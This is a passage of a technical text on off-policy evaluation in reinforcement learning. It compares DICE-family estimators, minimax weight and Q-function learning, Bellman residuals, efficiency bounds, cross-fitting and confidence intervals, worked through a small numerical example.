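When γ is below 1, each program has exactly one feasible point. If two functions satisfied the Bellman equation, their difference g would satisfy g = γP^π g. Each entry of P^π g is an average of values of g, so the largest absolute value of g would be at most γ times itself, which is possible only if g is zero. With finitely many pairs, this means that the matrix I − γP^π is invertible. Its transpose is therefore invertible, so the flow equation also has exactly one solution.

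The only feasible point is therefore d^π in the first program and Q^π in the second. The first program's value is the occupancy form of the return and the second's is the value form, so both equal J(π). In the running example, these points are the d^π and Q^π columns of the first table, and both objectives equal 0.25.

The constraints alone determine the solution, so it doesn't matter whether the program maximizes or minimizes its objective. This allowed Nachum and Dai to derive DualDICE by changing the objective. Replacing the mean reward with zero gives minimax weight learning instead.

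The older linear program for finding the best policy looks similar but has a different answer. It only requires the total flow through each state to balance, which leaves the choice of actions unconstrained. Chen and colleagues give this version when they describe the DICE family as policy evaluation. In the running example, its value is 1, the return from always taking b, instead of 0.25. The saddle-point objective they give next does use the target policy's actions.

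To form the Lagrangian of the first program, multiply the violation of the flow equation at each pair by q and add the total to the mean reward. With d = w·d^D, this gives

E_D[w r] + {(1−γ) E[q(s0,a0)] − E_D[w(q − γP^π q)]} = L(w,q)

The second program gives the same expression when w·d^D is the multiplier on the Bellman equation. Maximizing over w and minimizing over q gives w* and Q^π.

### Why plain gradient steps fail

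L is linear in w and linear in q, so the obvious algorithm, which takes small steps that raise L in w and lower it in q, circles the solution and drifts away from it. DualDICE's steps would do the same without its penalty.

In a process with one state and one action, with γ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the squared distance from the solution grows by 0.25% per step, so the distance doubles about every 555 steps. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't reverse it.

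The textbook remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds the squared violations of the constraints. They are zero at the solution, so they add curvature without moving it. Here, however, each violation contains an average over transitions, and squaring it brings back the double-sampling problem. Yang and colleagues instead consider terms that an analyst can compute from single transitions:

L(w,q) + α_q E_D[f1(q)] − α_w E_D[f2(w)]

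The functions f1 and f2 are convex, for example x²/2. Three further options are to leave the reward out of L during training, to require w ≥ 0, and to require E_D[w] = 1.

Each penalty relaxes one of the two equations. If α_w = 1 and f2(x) = x²/2, the best w for a given q is the expected residual of q. At the solution, the residual therefore equals w* instead of zero, so q is wrong. The weights are still correct, as in DualDICE, because q has no penalty.

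A penalty on q has the opposite effect, leaving q correct but making w wrong. Maximizing over w still enforces the Bellman equation, so q = Q^π, but the flow equation now holds only with an additional inflow of q·d^D at every state-action pair. Leaving out the reward removes this error. The Bellman equation becomes q = γP^π q, whose only solution is zero, so the additional inflow is also zero and w = w*. However, q then contains no information about the return.

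The last two options add conditions that w* already satisfies, to steer training away from impossible weights. With a neural network, the usual way to ensure w ≥ 0 is to square the output.

### Why the scale of the weights disappears at γ = 1

For the constant test function q = 1, the flow equation requires

(1−γ) E_D[w] = 1−γ

When γ is below 1, this condition forces the weights to average 1, but only weakly if γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, weights that average 0.5 miss it by just 0.005. At γ = 1, the condition becomes 0 = 0. Every multiple of the correct weights, including zero, then passes every test.

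In the running example without discounting, the correct weights are 2, 0, 2 and 0, which give the long-run average reward of 0.5. The weights 1, 0, 1 and 0 satisfy the same equations but give 0.25. DualDICE's penalty on w would worsen the error, because it favors the smallest multiple of these weights, which is zero.

Adding E_D[w] = 1 as a constraint restores the scale. It also adds a number λ, the constraint's multiplier, to the second program. At γ = 1 that program becomes

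minimize λ subject to q = r + P^π q − λ

In its solution, λ equals the average reward, and q is determined only up to a constant. In the example, λ is 0.5 and q(2,a) is 1 more than q(1,a).

### GenDICE

*GenDICE* was the first in this family to add normalization, so that the same procedure would work with and without discounting. It compares the weighted data distribution w·d^D with the result of applying the right side of the flow equation to that distribution. To measure the difference, it recommends the chi-square divergence, which is the squared violation of the flow equation at each pair, divided by w·d^D and summed over all pairs. It then adds the normalization penalty (κ/2)(E_D[w] − 1)².

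Penalties of this kind usually enforce a constraint only as κ grows without limit, which would make the gradients very noisy. The paper proves that any positive κ is enough here, because w* makes both terms zero and no other nonnegative weights do. Fenchel duality then removes the square inside the divergence, as in DualDICE, and gives a maximum over test functions f of

B(w,f) − ¼ E_D[w f²]

plus the normalization penalty. This is a penalty on the test function, with the reward left out.

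The GenDICE experiments included estimating the PageRank of web pages from a sample of transitions between them, a problem with no policy or reward. PageRank is the long-run share of visits each page gets from someone following links at random, so the flow equation applies directly. On a synthetic network of 100 pages with 20,000 sampled transitions, GenDICE was more accurate than estimating the 10,000 entries of the transition matrix and then solving for the visit shares.

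In the control tests, removing the normalization penalty led to a trivial solution. GenDICE remained stable with discount factors from 0.95 to 1, while DualDICE became unstable as the factor grew. On the PageRank problem, results changed little for κ between 0.1 and 5, although larger values increased the variance.

### What GradientDICE changed

In *GradientDICE*, Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020) objected to the division by w·d^D because a divergence compares two probability distributions, and w·d^D need not be a probability distribution during training. With negative weights the chi-square expression can be negative, and then w* no longer gives the minimum. GenDICE therefore needs w ≥ 0. The saddle-point problem is tractable when the objective is convex in the parameters of w and concave in those of f, but squaring a network's output to keep w nonnegative destroys this property. This happens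 even with a separate parameter for every state-action pair.

Their counterexample has one state, two equally likely actions and γ = 1, so both correct weights are 1. Every gradient is zero when both parameters of w are zero, f is zero, and the multiplier for the normalization penalty is −1. Training then stops with weights of zero, the solution that normalization was supposed to exclude. This point is unstable because any small nonzero parameter would grow. The example therefore disproves the general guarantee but doesn't show that GenDICE usually gets stuck.

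GradientDICE divides the squared violation by d^D alone:

½ Σ (violation of the flow equation)² / d^D + (κ/2)(E_D[w] − 1)²

This cannot be negative, whatever the sign of the weights, so the constraint w ≥ 0 is unnecessary. Dividing by d^D turns the sum into an average over the data, which the analyst can estimate. After Fenchel duality, the penalty on the test function is ½E_D[f²], which does not contain w, so the objective is linear in w. The first term is half the largest squared imbalance over all test functions with mean square at most 1. In that sense, GradientDICE is minimax weight learning with a particular test class and a normalization penalty. For w = 1 in the running example, the first term is 0.5625 and the second is zero.

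Zhang and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges for linear functions. At γ = 1, the proof needs an additional penalty on the coefficients of w, which biases the answer. They showed that this bias disappears as the penalty shrinks if the features can represent w* and meet a stricter condition. The stricter condition holds at least when every pair has its own parameter.

The GradientDICE paper tested its method on two versions of a 13-state chain with six discount factors from 0.1 to 1. GradientDICE ended with a lower error in the weights than GenDICE in four of six tasks when each state-action pair had its own parameter, and in five of six with linear features. Its learning curves were steadier in every task. DualDICE was best at γ = 0.1 but became unstable at higher values.

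On Reacher with neural networks, GradientDICE and GenDICE ended with similar errors, although GradientDICE's curves were again steadier. DualDICE was steadier than either but learned more slowly, and it did not work at γ = 1. All these tests used the learning rates that gave the lowest true error at the end of training, a choice that an analyst with only a log cannot make.

### The methods in one scheme

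Yang and colleagues describe each method by the options it uses:

| Method | Penalty on q | Penalty on w | Reward in training | w ≥ 0 | E_D[w] = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax weight learning (MWL) | no | no | no | no | no |
| DualDICE | no | yes | no | no | no |
| GenDICE | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| GradientDICE | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| LSTDQ (linear functions) | either one | either one | see below | no | no |
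| BestDICE | no | yes | yes or no | yes | yes |

BestDICE is the combination that did best in their own experiments. DualDICE's auxiliary function ν appears in the scheme as −q.

The table simplifies GenDICE. According to Yang and colleagues, GenDICE differs from GradientDICE only in requiring w ≥ 0. But GenDICE's penalty on the test function also contains the factor w, and removing that factor allowed GradientDICE to drop the requirement. Both methods also use a squared penalty for normalization, whereas the scheme treats normalization as an exact constraint.

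LSTDQ fits several rows because, when w and q use the same linear features, a penalty on q doesn't change the estimated return, and neither does DualDICE's penalty on w. If training includes the reward, the penalized q still solves the LSTDQ equations. If it doesn't, the weights still solve the equations from minimax weight learning, which give the same return. The choice of penalty does matter when w and q are neural networks or come from different function classes, and it affects how quickly training converges.

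### Three ways to read off the return

Training produces both w and q, which give three estimates of the return: (1−γ)E[q(s0,a0)] from q alone, E_D[w r] from w alone, and L(w,q), with the reward included, from both. If the normalization constraint is used, the q estimate also includes λ.

With half the square as the penalty, strength 1 and no sign constraint, exact optimization gives these results in the running example, where the true return is 0.25:

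| Penalty on | Reward in training | From q | From w | From L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | yes | −2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| w | no | −2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| q | yes | 0.25 | 2.41 | 0.25 |
| q | no | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the third row the weights are 5.375, 1.75, 6.125 and 1.75, and they average 3.75 instead of 1. The error in the estimate from w is the mean of (Q^π)² over the data, so multiplying all rewards by 10 would multiply the error by 100. L is correct in every row because either w or q is correct.

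The option of requiring w ≥ 0 doubles the number of configurations to eight. Yang and colleagues show that the estimate from w is unbiased in six of them, while the estimate from q is unbiased in one, the third row without the sign constraint. L is unbiased in seven. Here, "unbiased" means correct with unlimited data, unrestricted functions and complete optimization.

The exception for L is the third row with w ≥ 0. The constraint has no effect in the running example, where the weights in that row are already positive, but it can change the solution when rewards are negative. In a process with one state, one action, a reward of −1 and γ = 0.5, the true return is −1, and without the constraint the penalty on q would push the weight to −3. With the constraint, the weight is 0 and q is −0.5 instead of −2. The estimates from q and L are then both −0.25, and the estimate from w is 0.

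### The 2020 experiments

Yang and colleagues compared these choices on three simulated tasks, each with 400 logged trajectories, and used γ = 0.99 in most runs. One task, Grid, is a 10 × 10 board like the one used to tune DualDICE's penalty. Its target policy mixes the best policy with 10% random moves, and the logging policies use 70% or 30%. The other two tasks are Reacher and a version of Cartpole that never ends.

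The estimate from w was consistently the best, and the estimate from q was much worse. L often improved on the estimate from q but varied more than the estimate from w. The paper's explanation is that L is unbiased when either function is correct, but in practice training leaves errors in both. L then contains both errors, while the estimate from w contains only one.

When the penalty is on w, the scheme suggests a further reason. Since L is linear in w and L(w*,q) = J, the error in L is the average of (w − w*) times the expected residual of q. The penalty makes that residual equal to w* instead of zero. In the running example, a weight at (1,a) that is too high by 0.4 would add 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3 to L, which is more than the return. It would add nothing to the estimate from w, because the reward at that pair is zero.

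Another experiment changed the rewards, which originally lay between 0 and 1 on Grid, by multiplying them by 10 or 100, adding 5 or 10, or applying an exponential. The estimates were then converted back to the original scale. With linear functions and the original rewards, all three estimates eventually reached roughly the same value, with q by far the slowest. After the rewards were scaled or shifted, q did not converge within the same number of steps. With neural networks, the estimates from w stayed about the same, while those from q and L were sensitive to the change in rewards. Target networks, which are slowly updated copies of q that stabilize its training, helped on Reacher but did not remove the sensitivity.

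The discount factor explains much of this. Adding 10 to every reward adds 10/(1−γ) = 1,000 to every value of Q^π at γ = 0.99, and the network has to learn this increase through many small updates. The correct weights do not depend on the reward. But an analyst can rescale and center the rewards before training, so the experiment overstates the practical disadvantage of using q.

The remaining comparisons used the estimate from w. Penalizing w gave better results than penalizing q, and penalizing q while including the reward in training produced the bias that the theory predicts. With the penalty on w, including the reward helped only slightly. Removing the normalization constraint made training less stable and increased the error, even with discounting.

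Removing the constraint w ≥ 0 was also harmful, even though the networks enforced it by squaring their output, which Zhang and colleagues had criticized. The two results are compatible because dropping the constraint gave GradientDICE a convergence proof for linear functions, whereas with networks the objective is not convex-concave in the parameters even without the constraint.

The paper also tests minimizing over q alone, using a single sampled next state inside the square. This avoids optimizing two functions against each other but introduces double-sampling bias. It reduced the variance on Grid and gave better estimates on Cartpole, but it was biased on Reacher, where actions are continuous. The paper recommends it only for tasks with discrete actions and little randomness in the transitions.

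BestDICE combines the choices that did best: a penalty on w, the reward in training, both constraints, and the estimate from w. It was more stable and accurate than methods trained on the plain Lagrangian, including minimax weight learning with neural networks. But Che and colleagues wrote in 2025 that its stability needs improvement. In their tests it was less accurate than off-policy temporal-difference learning, which estimates the return from q. The poor results for q in the 2020 experiments may therefore come from training it on a saddle-point objective, and they do not show that value functions are a worse basis for evaluation than weights.

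## Learning a value function and correcting it with weighted residuals

The evaluation expression L(w,q) equals the return if either the weight function w or the value function q is correct. An analyst can therefore start from the value function as easily as from the weights, using weight functions as the tests. Combining estimates of both functions may give a more accurate result than using either alone.

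### Minimax Q-function learning

By the value-error formula, the start value of q misses the return by the mean residual over the target policy's visits:

J(π) − (1−γ) E[q(s0,a0)] = E_D[w*(r + γP^π q − q)]

If the analyst knew w*, one equation would be enough: make the right side zero. Uehara and colleagues replace the unknown w* with a class G of weight functions that probably contains it. They then search a class of candidate value functions for the one whose weighted residuals are small for every g in G:

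minimize over q: the maximum over g in G of (E_D[g(s,a)(r + γq(s',a') − q(s,a))])²

This method is called minimax Q-function learning (MQL). It estimates the return as the normalized start value of its solution. Its error bound mirrors the one for minimax weight learning (MWL). If w* is a weighted average of functions in G, the error in the return estimate from any q is at most the largest weighted residual of q over G.

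In the running example, let G contain the indicator functions of the four state-action pairs. Each function requires the expected residual to be zero at its pair, which is the Bellman equation there, and only Q^π satisfies all four equations. If the value functions and weight functions are linear in the same features, MQL is LSTDQ, so it gives the same estimate of the return as MWL.

A much simpler q can pass when the test class is small. If G contains only w*, the constant function q = J(π)/(1−γ) passes. In the running example this constant is 0.5, and its expected residuals are −0.25 at (1,a) and 0.75 at (2,a). Their mean under d^π is 0.75 × (−0.25) + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0, and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is correct. But this constant works only for one start distribution. If the agent started in state 2, the return would be 0.75, and the constant would still give 0.25.

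MQL requires a test class that can detect the relevant residuals, as van der Laan and Kallus put it. It does not need Bellman completeness, the condition that applying the Bellman update to any function in the class of value functions gives another function in that class.

With a kernel K, the inner maximum again has a formula. Write δ for the sampled residual r + γq(s',a') − q(s,a) of a transition and x for its pair. The largest squared weighted residual over functions of norm at most 1 is

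E[δ_1 δ_2 K(x_1,x_2)]

where the subscripts refer to two independent transitions. This formula avoids the double-sampling problem. Two different transitions have independent noise, so the product of their residuals has the right mean, as long as the sample average leaves out each transition's product with itself. Nobody has to return to the same pair twice, because the kernel compares residuals at similar pairs.

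### Average and squared Bellman errors

Many older methods fit q by minimizing the mean squared residual over the data. This criterion is also a special case of MQL. Let G contain every function g with E_D[g²] ≤ 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst g is proportional to the expected residual itself, and

max over g of (E_D[g(r + γP^π q − q)])² = E_D[(r + γP^π q − q)²]

The right side is the squared Bellman error. Uehara and colleagues use this equation to explain why nobody can estimate that error reliably from a log with many states. The error corresponds to a test class so rich that checking every function in it would take far more data than the analyst has. A very narrow kernel has the same difficulty because only transitions from nearly identical pairs contribute, and a log of continuous states contains few such transitions.

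The squared error also answers a different question from the average error. Suppose that in the running example q must be constant. Each constant c has expected residual r − 0.5c, and the two criteria prefer different values of c:

| Constant q | Residual at (1,a) | Residual at the other pairs | Mean square over the data | Mean under d^π | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4375 | 0 | 0.25 |
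| 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

The constant 1.5 minimizes the squared error over the data but gives only the plain average of the logged rewards. The constant 0.5 gives the correct return, even though its squared error is more than twice as large. The squared error includes every residual, even those at action b, which the target policy never takes. The average under d^π gives those pairs zero weight, and the remaining positive and negative residuals offset each other.

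### Small residuals with large value errors

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied how far q can be from Q^π when its squared residuals are small. Write e = q − Q^π for the value error. Subtracting the Bellman equation for Q^π shows that the expected residual of q is

r + γP^π q − q = γP^π e − e

The residual is therefore a difference between errors at successive pairs, and errors of the same sign largely cancel. If q is too high by 100 everywhere and γ = 0.99, every residual is −1. If the errors are instead +1 or −1 at random, independently at each pair, the average absolute residual is about 1. So residuals of about the same size can result from value errors of 1 or 100.

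Missing data cause a second problem. Suppose a log contains one transition, from state s0 to state s1 with reward 0, in a process where every reward is 0. Setting q(s0) = C and q(s1) = C/γ makes the residual zero for any C, although the correct value is 0, because the log has no transition out of s1 to constrain q(s1). More generally, if the target policy can reach a state-action pair outside the log from one inside it, infinitely many wrong functions satisfy the Bellman equation on every logged transition.

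To test whether this matters in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues ran three methods on simulated robots. Bellman residual minimization adjusts q to reduce the squared sampled residuals. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) holds the next value fixed during each regression. Monte Carlo regresses observed returns on state-action pairs and does not use the Bellman equation. The simulators and target policies were deterministic, so the double-sampling problem could not explain any difference.

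They first trained all three on a single trajectory of 1,000 steps from the target policy on a running cheetah task, where no relevant transition was missing:

| Method | Mean absolute residual | Mean absolute value error |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimization | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 |

Ranking the methods by residual gives the reverse of their ranking by value error. Other experiments used data collected with noise added to the target policy's actions. At the highest noise level on a simulated humanoid, direct minimization reached a mean squared residual of 0.07, but its value error was 63% of the average true value. FQE had a mean squared residual of 484 and a value error of 10%. FQE had the lower value error on all 25 off-policy datasets.

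Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to which values each method can change. Direct minimization can lower a residual by changing the value of the next state-action pair, even when the log has no reward to check that value against. FQE can only move the current value toward its target, so it does well if the network generalizes sensibly to next pairs that are missing from the log. They note that this dependence on generalization makes FQE sensitive to its training settings.

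Residuals can still be useful for evaluation despite these results. On data from the target policy, the mean absolute residual bounds the value error, and the two were correlated when Fujimoto and colleagues compared functions trained by the same method. The weighted average in the identity also accounts for the constant error correctly. If q is 100 too high everywhere and γ = 0.99, the mean residual is −1, and the normalized start value is too high by exactly 1. Missing pairs are still a problem because w* does not exist without coverage.

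### The 2020 CartPole comparison

Uehara and colleagues tested MQL against MWL, DualDICE and the state weights of Liu and colleagues on CartPole. They added a little noise to the motion, made the reward depend on both state and action, and set γ = 0.999. All policies used the same trained value function Q and chose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), so a lower temperature τ made them greedier. The logging policy had τ = 1, and the four target policies had temperatures from 0.25 to 2.

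Each method trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and all except DualDICE used kernel test functions. The score was the squared error divided by the squared difference between the returns of the target and logging policies, so reporting the logging policy's return would score 1. Over 25 repetitions, MQL looked best overall, and MWL performed about as well as the earlier methods or better.

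This experiment is weak evidence for ranking the methods today. It covers one easy task, and the inventors of two of the methods ran it. They gave each kernel method a different kernel width, used a rearranged objective for MWL because it worked better in practice, and chose DualDICE's learning rates from a grid of 25 combinations. Uehara and colleagues caution that the methods are hard to compare directly because they need different kinds of function classes.

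Still, MQL did well here with a kernel, which left only q to train. This fits the suspicion that saddle-point training caused the poor estimates from q in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

### When both functions are wrong

In practice, neither learned function is exact. The error of the combination follows in one step from the identity J(π) = L(w*,q). Subtracting L(w*,q) from L(w,q) cancels the start value, which does not depend on the weights, and leaves

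L(w,q) − J(π) = E_D[(w − w*)(r + γP^π q − q)]

At each pair, the error in the weight multiplies the expected residual of q. If either factor is zero everywhere, the error is zero, which is the double robustness shown earlier. Replacing r by Q^π − γP^π Q^π expresses the residual through the error in the value function:

L(w,q) − J(π) = E_D[(w − w*)((Q^π − q) − γP^π(Q^π − q))]

Uehara and colleagues reverse the sign of this formula's second factor in their main text, but the proof in their appendix ends with the correct sign.

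Two cases from the running example show when the product helps. In both, pairs with action b have zero weight, so only pairs with action a matter. The true return is 0.25.

| w at (1,a) and (2,a) | q at (1,a) and (2,a) | From w alone | From q alone | L(w,q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 and 1.2 | 0.6 and 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 and 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

In the first case, the weight errors are −0.2 and 0.2, and the residuals are −0.1 and 0.1. The error of the combination is (0.02 + 0.02)/4 = 0.01, a fifth of the error of either estimate alone. Halving the errors in both functions would halve the error of each separate estimate, to 0.025, and quarter that of the combination, to 0.0025.

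In the second case, the weight errors are −1 and 1 and the residuals are −3 and 2, so the combined estimate is off by (3 + 2)/4 = 1.25. This error is smaller than the 1.75 from using the value function alone, but five times as large as the error from using the weights alone.

The difference follows from the formula. Using the weights alone is the same as setting q to zero, so the error is the average of (w − w*) times the reward. Adding a value function replaces the rewards with its residuals, which tends to help if the residuals are smaller in magnitude. In the second case, residuals of −3 and 2 replaced rewards of 0 and 1. Likewise, using q alone is the same as setting w to zero. Adding weights changes the weight error from −w* to w − w*, which tends to help if w is closer to w* than zero is.

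Combining learned weights w with a learned value function q can correct an error only if one contains information that was not used to fit the other. If MWL has found weights with zero imbalance on every function in its test class, adding any q from that class leaves the estimate unchanged, because L(w,q) is the weighted mean reward plus the imbalance on q. Likewise, adding weights to an MQL solution changes nothing if the weights come from the class used to test it.

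### The lowest possible variance

The product formula describes bias, but random rewards and transitions also limit how accurate any estimate of the policy's value can be, even when w* and Q^π are estimated perfectly. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) derived this limit for processes with a fixed number of steps. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) extended the theory to processes that never end.

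For n independent transitions and a known start distribution, the mean squared error of any regular estimator, multiplied by n, is in the limit at least the value that MWL reaches when every pair has its own feature:

E_D[w*² (r + γV^π(s') − Q^π(s,a))²]

Here V^π(s') is Q^π at the next state, averaged over the target policy's actions. The semiparametric efficiency bound is the lowest limiting variance a regular estimator can have, and an estimator that reaches it is efficient. "Regular" means, roughly, that changes to the process too small to detect in the data do not alter the estimator's limiting error. This rules out, for example, an estimator that always returns 0.25, which would have no error in the running example but would be wrong almost everywhere else.

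The residual in the bound has mean zero at every pair, so it is pure noise. In the running example its square is always 0.0625. The mean of w*² is (9 + 1)/4 = 2.5, so the bound is 2.5 × 0.0625 = 0.15625. With 10,000 transitions, the smallest possible standard error is about 0.004. The pair (1,a) accounts for 90% of the bound because its weight is 3. If the data followed the target policy's occupancy, every weight would be 1 and the bound would be 0.0625, so this log must contain 2.5 times as many transitions for the same accuracy.

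Knowing the logging policy does not lower the bound, because the return depends on the rewards and transitions, and the logging policy's probabilities carry no information about either. If the analyst has only a sample of start states, the bound includes another term for how much the value varies between them.

The bound depends on the assumptions about the process. The first paper shows that the bound generally grows exponentially with the number of steps if an estimator must also work when rewards and transitions depend on the entire history. Under the Markov property, it generally grows only polynomially.

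When the process has no final step, discounting offsets the exponential growth only if the discount factor is small enough. Suppose the logging policy in the running example chooses both actions with equal probability. The second moment of the cumulative ratio then doubles at every step, while discounting multiplies each step's contribution to the variance by another factor of γ². The total is finite if 2γ² is below 1, or γ below about 0.71. At higher discount factors, the bound for history-dependent processes is infinite. The ratios for single pairs at a given step never exceed 4, so an estimator that uses the Markov property has a finite bound at every γ below 1.

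The last improvement comes from assuming that the same rules apply at every step. The squared error can then shrink in proportion to the total number of transitions, rather than just the number of trajectories N. For 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps, that could reduce the typical error by a factor of about 10. Kallus and Uehara point out that older doubly robust estimators, which use a separate ratio for each step, do not achieve this even with perfect inputs. Fitting a single value function to all the steps does not help either, because the variance from the step-wise ratios remains.

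Some estimators built on the identity also fail to reach the bound. Minimax value learning (MVL), which Uehara and colleagues adapted from a 2019 method designed for data from the target policy, learns a function v of the state and uses the known action ratio ρ = π(a|s)/π0(a|s). The ratio can multiply the whole residual, ρ(r + γv(s') − v(s)), or only part of it, ρ(r + γv(s')) − v(s). Both versions have the same mean because ρ averages 1 in every state, but their noise differs. In the running example, when v has a separate value for each state, the estimator's variance times n approaches 0.16 for the first version and 0.72 for the second.

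The first version reaches the bound here only because the target policy is deterministic. In general, its limiting variance exceeds the bound by E_D[w*²(Q^π − V^π)²], because v(s) cannot account for differences between the target policy's actions. The doubly robust estimator of Tang and colleagues uses state functions in the same way, and Kallus and Uehara note that it too is inefficient even if both its inputs are exact.

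### Splitting the sample

Kallus and Uehara put learned functions into L(w,q) to reach the bound. They call the method double reinforcement learning, after double machine learning, a similar technique for estimating treatment effects. "Double" refers to learning both a value function and a ratio.

Fitting q and averaging its residuals on the same transitions can make the correction useless. Suppose we fit q in a small process by giving each state-action pair its own value and solving the Bellman equation with the observed frequencies. The residuals then average zero at every logged pair, so the correction term is zero whatever the weights and cannot reveal any error in q. This does no harm in a small process, because the fitted start value is already efficient. But a flexible network can fit the noise in its training data, which makes the residuals much smaller there than on new data.

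Cross-fitting avoids this by separating the two tasks:

1. Divide the transitions at random into two halves.
2. Fit w and q on the first half, then average the evaluation expression over the second.
3. Fit both functions again on the second half, and average over the first.
4. Average the two results.

Every transition contributes to the final average, but is evaluated only with functions fitted to other data. Without this sample splitting, the theory holds only if the fitted functions are limited in complexity, which the analyst may be unable to verify for a modern learning method.

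For independent transitions, the proof of efficiency assumes that the weights, the value estimates, and the ratio between the distributions of next states and logged states are bounded. Both fitted functions must converge to the correct ones, and the product of their root-mean-square errors must shrink faster than 1/√n. The product does so if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), and a faster rate for one function can make up for a slower rate for the other. At n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01, so errors of around 0.1 in both functions contribute a bias of around 0.01 or less, and the sampling noise is also on the order of 0.01. As n grows further, the bias becomes negligible compared with the noise, and the estimate is approximately normal with the variance in the bound.

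Double robustness is a weaker guarantee that holds under weaker conditions. The estimate still converges to the return if one of the two functions converges to the correct one, even if the other converges to a wrong one. It keeps the 1/√n rate if the function with the correct limit converges that fast. Flexible learners usually converge more slowly, and the estimate may then be no more accurate than the better of its two inputs.

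The method also works for logs in which each transition follows from the last. With the exact Q^π, the residual at each step has mean zero given everything that happened before, so residuals from different steps are uncorrelated and the variance is the same as for independent transitions. Weighted rewards are generally correlated across steps, because a good state often makes a good state more likely at the next step.

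Splitting such a log takes more care. With several trajectories, the analyst can assign whole trajectories to different halves. Kallus and Uehara cut a single long trajectory into four consecutive blocks and evaluate each block with functions fitted two blocks away, so the fitting and evaluation blocks are never adjacent. This is valid if dependence on the past fades quickly enough for distant blocks to be nearly independent.

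### Confidence intervals

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The analyst computes the standard error from the spread of w(r + γq(s',a') − q(s,a)) over the logged transitions. In the running example with 10,000 transitions and accurate functions, the interval extends about 0.008 on either side of the estimate.

The confidence interval has close to its nominal coverage only if the bias is much smaller than the standard error. In the first case above, with weights of 2.8 and 1.2 and values of 0.6 and 1.4, the bias is 0.01. If the analyst kept these functions fixed, the standard error at 10,000 transitions would be 0.0034, and the nominal 95% interval would contain the true return only about 16% of the time. The spread of the residuals doesn't reveal this bias, since it measures noise and not the product of the two errors.

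Other intervals use the identity to allow for errors in the functions themselves. Suppose Q^π belongs to a known class of value functions. For any fixed weights w, L(w,Q^π) is the return, so the return lies between the smallest and largest values of L(w,q) over the class:

min over q of L(w,q) ≤ J(π) ≤ max over q of L(w,q)

In the running example, suppose the value class contains Q^π and the bad guess with values 4 and 0. The interval is 0.25 to 1.5 with weights of 2 and 2, 0.25 to 0.5 with weights of 2.8 and 1.2, and the single point 0.25 with w*. An analyst can try many weights and keep the highest lower end and the lowest upper end. Exchanging the roles of values and weights gives an interval that is valid if w* belongs to the weight class, even if the value class does not contain Q^π.

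Jiang and Huang developed these minimax value intervals in 2020. The intervals' guarantee applies to exact averages, so their width reflects what the function classes leave undetermined. With a finite log, an analyst also has to allow for sampling error.

Two other methods from 2020 produce confidence intervals for the return. CoinDICE, by Dai and colleagues, uses the Lagrangian L to compute returns under slightly uneven reweightings of the logged transitions, and takes the lowest and highest as the ends of the interval. It does not need the logging policy. Its coverage approaches the chosen level as the log grows, provided the function classes are adequate. The method of Feng and colleagues uses kernel Bellman statistics to keep every candidate q whose kernel-weighted residuals are small enough to be due to chance. Its interval is the range of start values among the remaining candidates.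 If Q^π is one of the initial candidates, the interval contains the return with at least the chosen probability, even at a finite sample size.

*Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the kernel method comes with a proof of coverage but no bound on the interval's width, so a valid interval might be too wide to be useful. Its own method also works by elimination, and it bounds the width too. A candidate q survives if every test function f satisfies

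|average of f(s,a)(r + γq(s',a') − q(s,a))| ≤ √(ρ/n) × √(average of f² + λ)

Both averages are over the logged data. ρ grows with the required confidence and with the logarithm of the number of candidates and test functions, and λ is a small constant of order ρ/n. The last factor puts all test functions on the same scale and keeps a test function that is nearly zero on the logged pairs from eliminating candidates based on very few transitions. The interval again runs from the lowest to the highest start value among the surviving candidates.

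The coverage proof works if some candidate has zero average residual under every test function and the correct start value, even if the class does not contain Q^π. In the running example, suppose the candidates are constants c and the only test function is w*. The constant 0.5 meets both conditions, although it is far from Q^π in state 2. With exact averages and negligible λ, a constant is kept if |0.25 − 0.5c| ≤ √(2.5ρ/n). Since 0.5c is the estimated return, the interval is 0.25 ± √(2.5ρ/n), with a half-width of 0.016√ρ at n = 10,000.

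The 2.5 is the mean of w*² over the data, which also multiplied the noise in the efficiency bound. The interval is wider than the usual one because it must hold for every candidate and test function at once. Adding test functions can narrow it by eliminating more candidates, but each addition also raises ρ and loosens every other test. If no test function is close to w*, candidates with the wrong start value can pass no matter how large the log is, and the interval stays wide.

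## Fitting the weights by repeated regression, and coping with missing data

The flow equation also gives a method for training the weights without the second function that minimax weight learning and the DICE methods need. It starts from any weights, moves the weighted data one step forward under the target policy, mixes in initial states, and repeats until the weights stop changing.

### The update and its fixed point

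For weights w, the product w·d^D is the distribution of the weighted data. Putting it into the right side of the flow equation and dividing by d^D gives new weights:

Uw = [(1−γ) d0 + γ (P^π)ᵀ(w·d^D)] / d^D

Dividing the flow equation for d^π by d^D gives w* = Uw*, so the occupancy ratio w* is a fixed point of the update U. It is the only fixed point because the flow equation has only one solution. The imbalance from minimax weight learning is B(w,q) = E_D[(Uw − w)q], so if w has zero imbalance on every function q, then Uw = w.

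In the running example, two rounds are enough:

| Round | (1,a) | (1,b) | (2,a) | (2,b) | Weighted mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
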